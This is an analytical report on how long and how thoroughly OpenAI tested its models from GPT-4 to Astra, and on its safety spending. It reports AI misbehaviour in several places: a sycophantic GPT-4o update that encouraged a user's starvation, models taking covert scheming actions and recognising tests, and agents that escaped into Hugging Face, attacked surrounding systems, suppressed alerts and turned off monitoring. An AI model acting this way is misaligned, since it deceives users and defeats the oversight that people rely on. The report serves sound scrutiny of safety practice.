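For *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the 50 academics and other experts whom OpenAI hired to test GPT-4. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, got the model to suggest a new nerve agent. When he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found somewhere to have the compound made. Other testers checked whether the model would show prejudice, make false statements, or help with financial crime or cyberattacks.

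According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (2023), specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks worked with early versions of the model. OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain it, and the testers who studied security found its answers considerably safer over the months. Even if testers find the worst problems early, a long test gives the developer time to fix the model and let them try again.

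Many of the testers thought OpenAI had been rigorous. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who took part, said much more robust tests were needed before AI systems got the power of the internet.

The project lasted six months, but each expert worked on it for only 10 to 40 hours. Fifty people would therefore have worked between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, at most about what one person works in a year. Most of the people Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 did, their fees came to between $50,000 and $200,000.

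GPT-4 is also an imperfect baseline for OpenAI's behaviour during its lead, because OpenAI planned the testing before it had a mass product or a lead to defend. A six-month test that ended by 14 March 2023 must have started by mid-September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT's launch. But the other fifteen weeks came after the launch, and OpenAI didn't rush GPT-4 out to exploit ChatGPT's sudden success, though its largest investor was less patient.

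### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before either company released them to the public. Microsoft released a GPT-4 version of its Bing search engine to users in India without the board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper that summarised an investigation by The New Yorker.

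The Bing chatbot became notorious in February 2023, when it told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered it months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that its tests in India had used "earlier models". It later denied to The New York Times that the tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that they had.

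This was the episode Kokotajlo had cited, so the employees who suspected that Microsoft was using GPT-4 turned out to be right.

It is less clear what OpenAI's leaders knew. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft didn't tell them about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against it. Perhaps the staff who gave that advice didn't know that Microsoft had ignored it. McCauley, then a director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting where Altman hadn't mentioned it. Windows Central presents this as Altman withholding information from the board, and notes that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

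Microsoft made the decision, so the episode is poor evidence that OpenAI itself rushed its tests. The joint board could not act on a test that nobody had submitted to it. The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also warned against the wider Bing launch in early 2023, because GPT-4 still gave inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead then too, so members of the public were using GPT-4 while OpenAI was still preparing it for release.

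### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI issued the first version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, when GPT-4 was still the leading model. It covered four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. The ratings with safeguards all had to be medium or lower for OpenAI to release a model, and high or lower for it to continue developing one.

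To rate a model, the Preparedness team might ask trained biologists to write instructions for making a dangerous biological agent. Some would have only a search engine, and others would also have the model. If those with the model did no better, it would count as low risk on that test. OpenAI also promised to test versions it had trained for the misuse being tested, since criminals might do the same. Tests like these take time to set up because someone has to recruit the biologists or train the extra version.

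OpenAI promised to run its tests before, during and after training, and whenever the effective compute behind a model more than doubled. Independent third parties would audit the results, though the Safety Advisory Group would decide how often. OpenAI set no minimum testing time, so it could meet these commitments in a week if it finished the tests by then.

The committee could only advise. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he chose, made the decision and didn't have to wait for the committee's view. The board of directors could reverse the decision.

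### GPT-4o's single week

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first major test of these rules. The Washington Post reported that July that testers had compressed the severe-risk evaluations into a single week. Three people familiar with the work said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a date OpenAI's leaders had already set, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

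The launch party attracted most of the attention, but it's weak evidence by itself. Companies book events in advance and can cancel them, and the employees dismayed by the rush also expected GPT-4o to pass. It matters more whether a bad test result could have changed the launch.

A member of the Preparedness team, whom OpenAI made available anonymously, said it could have. He had realised in April that time would be short and had agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution, but it was designed to keep the May release date as well as to protect the public.

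The team rehearsed for several weeks so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It also arranged for human evaluators in different cities to stand by, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI may therefore have spent at least as much on outside testers for GPT-4o's one week of testing as it had for GPT-4's six months. Preparation can shorten a test, but people can't analyse results until they have them. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group beforehand that it would have limited time to analyse the findings.

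Both sides agree on how long the test lasted, so this is the best established of the short testing times, but they disagree about whether it was long enough. The team member said a week had been sufficient, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed" and recalled the team saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. OpenAI did postpone GPT-4o's new voice feature until the autumn because safety tests were still under way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

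In the same Washington Post article, Saunders, who evidently wasn't surprised by the rush over GPT-4o, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, three months before GPT-4o, so he was describing OpenAI while GPT-4 was still in first place. He gave no testing times, and he worked on alignment research rather than on pre-release tests.

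### Days for o3

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. It cited eight people familiar with the tests, who described them as shorter and less thorough, with fewer people and resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). One person testing the forthcoming o3 model called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should have become more cautious as its models grew more capable (*OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, City AM).

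Two of the complaints were about the testing method. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models specially trained for misuse, but had done so only with older and weaker models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave such a result only for GPT-4o. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, versions saved before training is finished. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test one version and release another.

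Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems at the time, replied that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated tests. The company said that its checkpoints were almost identical to the finished models. It also said that it documented its methods openly and that no agreed standard required special training for misuse. That's a fair description of the industry, but OpenAI had set itself such a standard in 2023.

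METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested o3 for OpenAI before its release and made a milder version of the same complaint on the record. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time". METR also used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

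METR relies on developers for early access to their models, which gives it a reason to be tactful, so its statement supports the anonymous testers on the main point. The statement doesn't show that METR had only days for testing. Eight people's experience also can't establish how long all of o3's testing lasted, because some teams may have started much earlier than others.

### The revised rules

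Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its framework. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a document of this length takes more than four days to write, but several of the changes relate directly to what the testers had said.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides tests for severe risks into two kinds. Every model the rules cover goes through automated "scalable evaluations", which measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. A deep dive, which may involve human experts, laboratory studies or outside organisations, follows if the Safety Advisory Group asks for one. The group can clear a model without a deep dive if its automated scores stay below levels fixed in advance. OpenAI explained that it was improving models more often and needed tests that could keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment".

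| | 2023 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; AI that improves itself |
| Condition for release | Rating of medium or lower with safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, if the model reaches the High level |
| Testing of specially trained versions | Promised for each kind of misuse | Depends on the access users will have, for example if OpenAI publishes the model itself |
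| Outside testers | Independent audits, as often as the committee decides | If OpenAI thinks deeper tests are warranted, and "when available and feasible" |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | Given lower priority |
| Final decision | Chief executive or a person he chooses; board can reverse it | The same |

OpenAI had reasons for some of these changes. A criminal who can use a model only through OpenAI's website can't freely retrain it, so testing a retrained version may exaggerate the danger. The new rules still require testing a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, which captures part of this risk. They also include more detail than the old ones on how OpenAI will check that its safeguards work. But OpenAI did change the promise it made in 2023 about retrained models.

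The most disputed addition in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

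The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little once criminals can get the same help from another. Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on the same clause. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and a company somewhat safer than the least careful developer may still be unsafe. If several companies adopted such a clause, each could cite the others to justify relaxing its own rules. OpenAI acknowledged this danger when it wrote that the last condition was meant to prevent a race to the bottom.

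The clause applies to safeguards and doesn't mention testing time. It is useful only to a company whose lead has shrunk, so OpenAI could hardly have used it in 2023, when no rival had a model as capable as GPT-4.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI didn't say clearly how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also specified almost nothing about the tests themselves and, as in 2023, set no minimum testing period.

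### The update that flattered users

Ten days after publishing these rules, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that it had to withdraw. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement to go hungry, ChatGPT replied that it celebrated "the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

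In its account of the failure, OpenAI says that during training it rewards a model for answers that score well on several measures, such as being correct, safe and helpful. For this update it added a reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new reward made the model more agreeable. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

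The update went through the normal review. It did well on the automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says OpenAI had told them to concentrate on tone and style, which would help explain their feedback.

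OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The test scores were good, but a few experienced people were uneasy. OpenAI's managers went with the scores, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's flattery was an obvious problem. That night OpenAI reduced it by changing the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The original instructions may have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said that the update had launched with instructions that had unintended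 effects.

The Tech Brief treats these facts as signs that OpenAI released the update too early. A longer review might have given uneasy testers time to work out what was bothering them. But more days of the same automated tests would have produced the same good scores, and a trial with more users might only have added to the approval. OpenAI needed extra time less than it needed a test for flattery and testers with the authority to delay a launch over their doubts.

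The severe-risk rules wouldn't have caught the problem either. They apply to minor updates only if a model's abilities increase unexpectedly, and they don't cover sycophancy. OpenAI had also measured hallucination and deception mostly to track its progress, without letting them block a launch. It promised to let these and other behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before launch.

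### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release. After further evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

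OpenAI's evaluation of Astra's hacking abilities therefore lasted at least 25 days, or somewhat longer including the work behind the first announcement. But OpenAI had paused any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that Astra's workloads were still on hold on 18 August. As with GPT-4, testing took up only part of the period.

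| Model | Reported time | Who tested it | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About six months | 50 outside experts, for 10 to 40 hours each | Early versions, which OpenAI retrained | Murgia |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week for severe risks | Preparedness team and hired evaluators | Launch version, after tests of an earlier one | Washington Post, in the Sun Journal |
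| o3 (April 2025) | Days for some testers | Staff and outside groups | Often a checkpoint | Financial Times, in The Decoder |
| o3 (April 2025) | "A relatively short time" | METR | Pre-release version with simple scaffolds | METR, in TechCrunch |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | At least 25 days, including a partial pause | OpenAI, with outside tests planned before release | Pre-release version | Help Net Security and OpenAI |

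These figures don't form a single trend. The GPT-4 figure covers all red teaming, the GPT-4o figure covers only the severe-risk tests on the launch version, and the o3 figure comes from testers who felt they had too little time. Counting from OpenAI's first tests of any version of GPT-4o would give a figure longer than a week. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the date each group of testers received each version. Under its 2025 rules, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope and results of its tests, but not how long they took.

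The critics' general claim still seems right for 2024 and 2025. People inside and outside OpenAI complained that testing of two models was rushed, a member of its Preparedness team accepted part of the criticism, and the company defended faster testing as a deliberate policy.

The policy changed again after the Hugging Face incident. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, OpenAI wrote that a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and it had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

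### Whether shorter tests were worse

GPT-4 provides the best evidence that testing time matters. A tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing, and The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble* repeats the point. A week-long test would presumably have missed them.

However, GPT-4's testers started with almost nothing. They had to invent their questions and learn how to get dangerous answers out of an unfamiliar kind of system. By 2025 OpenAI had collections of questions and software that could run them on a new model in hours, so some of the work done in those two months didn't have to be repeated. But automation helps most with dangers that somebody has already thought of, and nobody had written a test for the danger posed by the flattering update.

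OpenAI also has a reasonable case for testing checkpoints, because testers who get an almost finished model a month before launch may learn more than testers who get the finished one for three days. Testing a checkpoint misses any ability that the last stage of training adds, so developers need to allow a margin for error or run a quick second test at the end. GPT-4o's fallback plan avoided this problem because the team had already examined the reserve version.

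A short test is better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Testers who get a model to design a working weapon on the first day know it can, but if they fail for a week, they may simply not have found the right approach. When METR tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, in 2024, it found no abilities beyond those of the best public models, but it could not confidently say how capable o1-preview might be with more effort. OpenAI itself wrote in its 2025 framework that it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

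A short testing period matters more the closer a model is to being dangerous. A week is reasonable for confirming that a model falls far short of helping anyone build a weapon if testers already expect that, as most of GPT-4o's testers did. Testers would learn very little in a week about whether a model near that threshold was dangerous.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release, but that it was now "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. By that account, it was about to lose its safety margin in the same month that its testers complained of having only days to test. This makes the rushed testing of GPT-4o easier to defend than that of o3.

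No known catastrophe followed the release of either model. This is some evidence that the tests' conclusion was correct, but only weak evidence that the tests were good, because a harmless model would have passed any test, however short.

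## What did OpenAI spend on safety, and what prompted the spending?

OpenAI paid for a lot of safety work after it closed the Superalignment team, but it doesn't appear to have published the total cost. Outsiders know much more about its safety work up to mid-2026 than about the cost. OpenAI gave more detail in the summer of 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and by then it was probably spending much more on safety.

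The timing of this spending matters as well as its size, because money a company spends before anything goes wrong is good evidence of what its managers value. After a public failure, regulators, customers or investors may leave them little choice but to spend, though the money may do as much good.

| Measure | Date | What came before it | Who required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to outside researchers | December 2023 | No incident | Nobody |
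| Board safety committee | May 2024 | The end of the Superalignment team | Nobody at first; California from 2025 |
| Research on deceptive models | September 2025 | No incident | Nobody |
| Slower work on Astra | August 2026 | A worrying test result, weeks after the breach | OpenAI's own rules |
| Two-week training pause and wider monitoring | August 2026 | The breach and the same test result | Nobody, though officials were demanding answers |
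| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known |
| Embedded assessments | November 2026 | The breach and a similar promise by Anthropic | A nonbinding agreement with the White House |

### The board's safety committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee at the end of May 2024, less than two weeks after the company confirmed that Superalignment was closing. When OpenAI announced the committee, it also said it was training its next leading model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. Altman was one of the first members but left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent under Kolter and gave it the authority to delay a release over safety concerns.

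The committee became a legal obligation in 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could complicate or even stop OpenAI's restructuring that year. In a September letter, they wrote that OpenAI and the rest of the industry were "not where they need to be" on safety, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). They cited a 16-year-old whose parents said he had killed himself after ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI had announced parental controls after the parents sued, two days before the letter.

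Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, then cleared the restructuring and signed a binding agreement with OpenAI. The agreement requires a committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, which summarises a Politico report in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

A committee costs little to run, so its value depends on whether it uses its authority. OpenAI doesn't appear to have reported the committee delaying a release. It also didn't mention the committee in either of its main posts about slowing down Astra. The members may have influenced those decisions privately, but outsiders can't tell.

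The OpenAI Foundation also made commitments to California. In May 2026 a coalition that included the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether the Foundation was keeping them and whether it was independent enough to oversee its own assets. The Foundation could fund a great deal of safety research with its 26 percent stake in OpenAI, but holding the stake isn't safety spending, and the Foundation also has other purposes.

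The clearest figure for safety funding from OpenAI's early years is still the $10 million in grants that it and Eric Schmidt offered outside researchers. If OpenAI had paid all of it, the grants would have equalled 0.5 percent of its annualized revenue in 2023, based on the company's figure of $2 billion (twice You and Bye's estimate), and about 0.15 percent of its estimated compute spending in 2024. By December 2025, Altman expected $20 billion in annualized revenue and OpenAI had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast*.

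### Research and testing before the breach

OpenAI continued to study the problem that Superalignment had worked on. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI reported on tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. It built the tests with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all took covert actions in some tests.

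The researchers then trained two OpenAI models to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent in o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

OpenAI acknowledged that rare but serious failures remained. Models were also getting better at recognising tests, which may explain some of the improvement. A model that schemes only when it does not detect a test would score well and still be dangerous.

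This study is some of the best evidence that OpenAI invested in long-term safety without being prompted by an incident. The company described harmful scheming as a future risk it was preparing for, much as Sutskever and Leike had described superintelligence. OpenAI didn't say how much compute or staff time the study took. Training two existing models to follow an extra set of rules would normally take far less compute than building a new one, so the research could have been valuable without costing much.

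OpenAI also paid for tests by outsiders and published results, some of which were unfavorable. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published what they found. The tests checked whether the models followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, invented facts or schemed. The exercise couldn't delay a launch because the models were already public, but it exposed each company's products to a competitor's criticism.

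Testers of OpenAI's o3 model complained that they had only days to test it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside organisations early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. It listed the American and British government AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. Early access could have given some testers more time than the complaints suggest, but OpenAI's answer doesn't include dates.

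That November, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presented outside assessments as protection against blind spots. But the testers depended on the company. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version without its usual restrictions, and the models' raw written reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

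In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which independently grades developers on six subjects, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outsiders. Anthropic ranked first on the other five subjects and overall. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it had no obvious reason to favor OpenAI. However, the grades only compare companies with one another, so OpenAI could rank first and still test too little.

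OpenAI had also paid for monitoring before the breach. It said this monitoring already covered many of its leading training runs and most of the coding agents its staff used. It had not monitored the tests in which the agents escaped.

### The pauses of August 2026

After the breach, OpenAI temporarily stopped its leading models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.

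OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August after introducing stricter requirements. It was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. It also moved staff from other work to security, safety and alignment.

The company wrote that these changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give an amount. Experts estimated that investigating the breach alone cost between $4 million and $15 million in compute, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, or $137 million a day, so the investigation would have used roughly 40 minutes to three hours of the company's compute spending.

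OpenAI probably gave up much more through the pauses, mostly in lost time. Other research and work on customer products continued, so it could have used some of the idle chips there. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, a real delay when companies release new models every few weeks. Customers also had to accept some inconvenience. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and it limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

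OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the simulation concerns a failure the company already knew about, so Astra's perfect score doesn't show that it would behave as well in a situation nobody had planned for.

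The breach and a worrying result from Astra's hacking tests caused the slowdown. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the test result on 7 August. Astra hadn't taken part in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI wrote that rule before Astra existed and followed it even though this delayed its own work, which is better evidence of a working safety process than a measure invented in response to criticism.

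The two-week training pause went further than the rules on Astra, and OpenAI seems to have chosen it freely. Altman said OpenAI had always intended to act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work. He wrote that the whole field would need common standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to a forum post titled *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

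But OpenAI was also under pressure. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general had told it that it might have broken the law and must keep its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Members of Congress wanted Altman to testify. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might punish either a delay or another breach. Nobody ordered OpenAI to pause, but doing nothing would have been hard to defend.

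### What the 20 percent overhead measures

OpenAI said in August that its new monitoring would use a lot of compute, and many reports repeated the figure of 20 percent. OpenAI put the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and said it varies greatly between jobs. Inference means running a model, which here includes both its attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning and its answers to customers.

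Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. This overhead would reach a fifth of OpenAI's total compute only if OpenAI used all its compute to run models and monitored every one of them.

At first OpenAI required the monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. From 7 August it also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. In September it said it would apply similar checks to customers' use of Astra-class models, so the monitored share of its compute was probably growing, but it hasn't published that share. The table shows what a full year of monitoring would cost at different shares, assuming OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on compute.

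| Share of OpenAI's compute that is monitored | Extra compute, compared with the total | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | $200 million |
| 10% | 2% | $1 billion |
| 50% | 10% | $5 billion |

Even the lowest of these figures is twenty times the size of the early grant programme. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said it wouldn't charge customers for the monitoring, so the company has to pay for it.

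Monitoring the tests that led to the breach might have prevented it and, at the August rate, would have added about a fifth to the cost of running the models in them. Instead, OpenAI had to investigate the breach, rebuild parts of its systems and delay its research. It couldn't have known in advance that this would happen, but the risk of an escape was foreseeable because its agents were attempting cyberattacks in those tests.

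### Why monitoring doesn't fulfil the 2023 pledge

The Superalignment pledge was for 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the monitoring overhead is 20 percent of whatever compute the monitored models use now. The bigger difference is the compute's purpose. The pledge was for research on aligning future systems much smarter than people, but the monitoring compute is used to watch models OpenAI has already built, so it doesn't count as a late delivery of the pledge.

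OpenAI has to pay for monitoring every time it runs a model, while research can produce a method that also works on the next model. If OpenAI ran half as many agents next year, its monitoring would cost about half as much, even though it had learned nothing more about how to align a superintelligence.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve, which is the problem the pledged research was meant to address. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. A month later, it reported that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both findings appear in California's lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

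The two kinds of work overlap. OpenAI uses AI systems to check other AI systems, an idea the Superalignment team studied, and the monitoring gives researchers real examples of misbehaviour to study. Leike included monitoring among the subjects he thought OpenAI neglected. But running a monitor is mostly an operating cost, and only the work of inventing and improving it resembles what OpenAI promised in 2023.

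Kwon's 2024 version of the pledge would make it much easier to count the monitoring toward it, because he said the compute was for safety work across the whole company. If OpenAI monitored a tenth of its compute for a year at its 2025 size of 1.9 gigawatts, the monitoring would use about 0.038 gigawatts. A fifth of its 2023 capacity was 0.04 gigawatts. On the narrowest reading of the pledge's amount and the loosest reading of its purpose, one year of routine monitoring could cover almost all of it.

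OpenAI hasn't made that claim. It said in August that it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but didn't give an amount. The amount would be much more useful for judging the pledge than the 20 percent overhead is.

### The release OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. It shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions this problem in a summary of its earlier coverage. The July breach had involved the same kind of failure.

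Withholding a finished model is one of the most expensive safety measures a developer can take. When OpenAI withheld one, it had already paid for the training and gave up the revenue the model would have earned. It acted on its own tests, before the public could use the model and discover the problem. In May 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had designed its fallback plan for GPT-4o to save the launch date.

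OpenAI kept releasing other new models, which limited the commercial damage. By November, its *Safety* page linked to GPT-6.1 Sol and to a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated 26 October. The decision to shelve the model also came two months after the breach, when another escape would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI might have made the same decision a year earlier, but there is no comparable case to show that it would have.

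The page also shows roughly how much safety work OpenAI was publishing by then. It lists nine items between 7 October and 9 November, including Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs, and a method for detecting misaligned models. One of the nine, GPT-6 Cyber, is a product launch.

### Outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with access similar to employees'. He was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic. The first result was a set of agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which OpenAI announced on 16 November.

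| Organisation | What it will examine | Time | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they may question |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about internal-only models |
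| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of these details come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes the announcements at length. OpenAI is to supply Apollo and Transluce with the compute they need for their tests, but the quoted announcements include no budget.

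The staff time is easier to compare. Six people working for four months is equivalent to one person working for two years, at least twice the time all 50 outside experts together spent on GPT-4. It is also far more than outsiders had after the Hugging Face breach, when two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

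Apollo also has better terms for publishing than METR had in June. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Its staff can use what they learn in conversation only if they confirm it independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for it, they can report the refusal.

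Several safety researchers said this still fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees can tell an outsider about problems that no document mentions. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before having a substantive conversation.

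OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets and model security, and some limits on a first attempt are reasonable, but Altman had promised employee-like access before the negotiations began. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, recalled asking colleagues why they were bargaining over access at all. He had reason to be critical, having lost his job in a dispute over sharing information, but the published terms support his main point.

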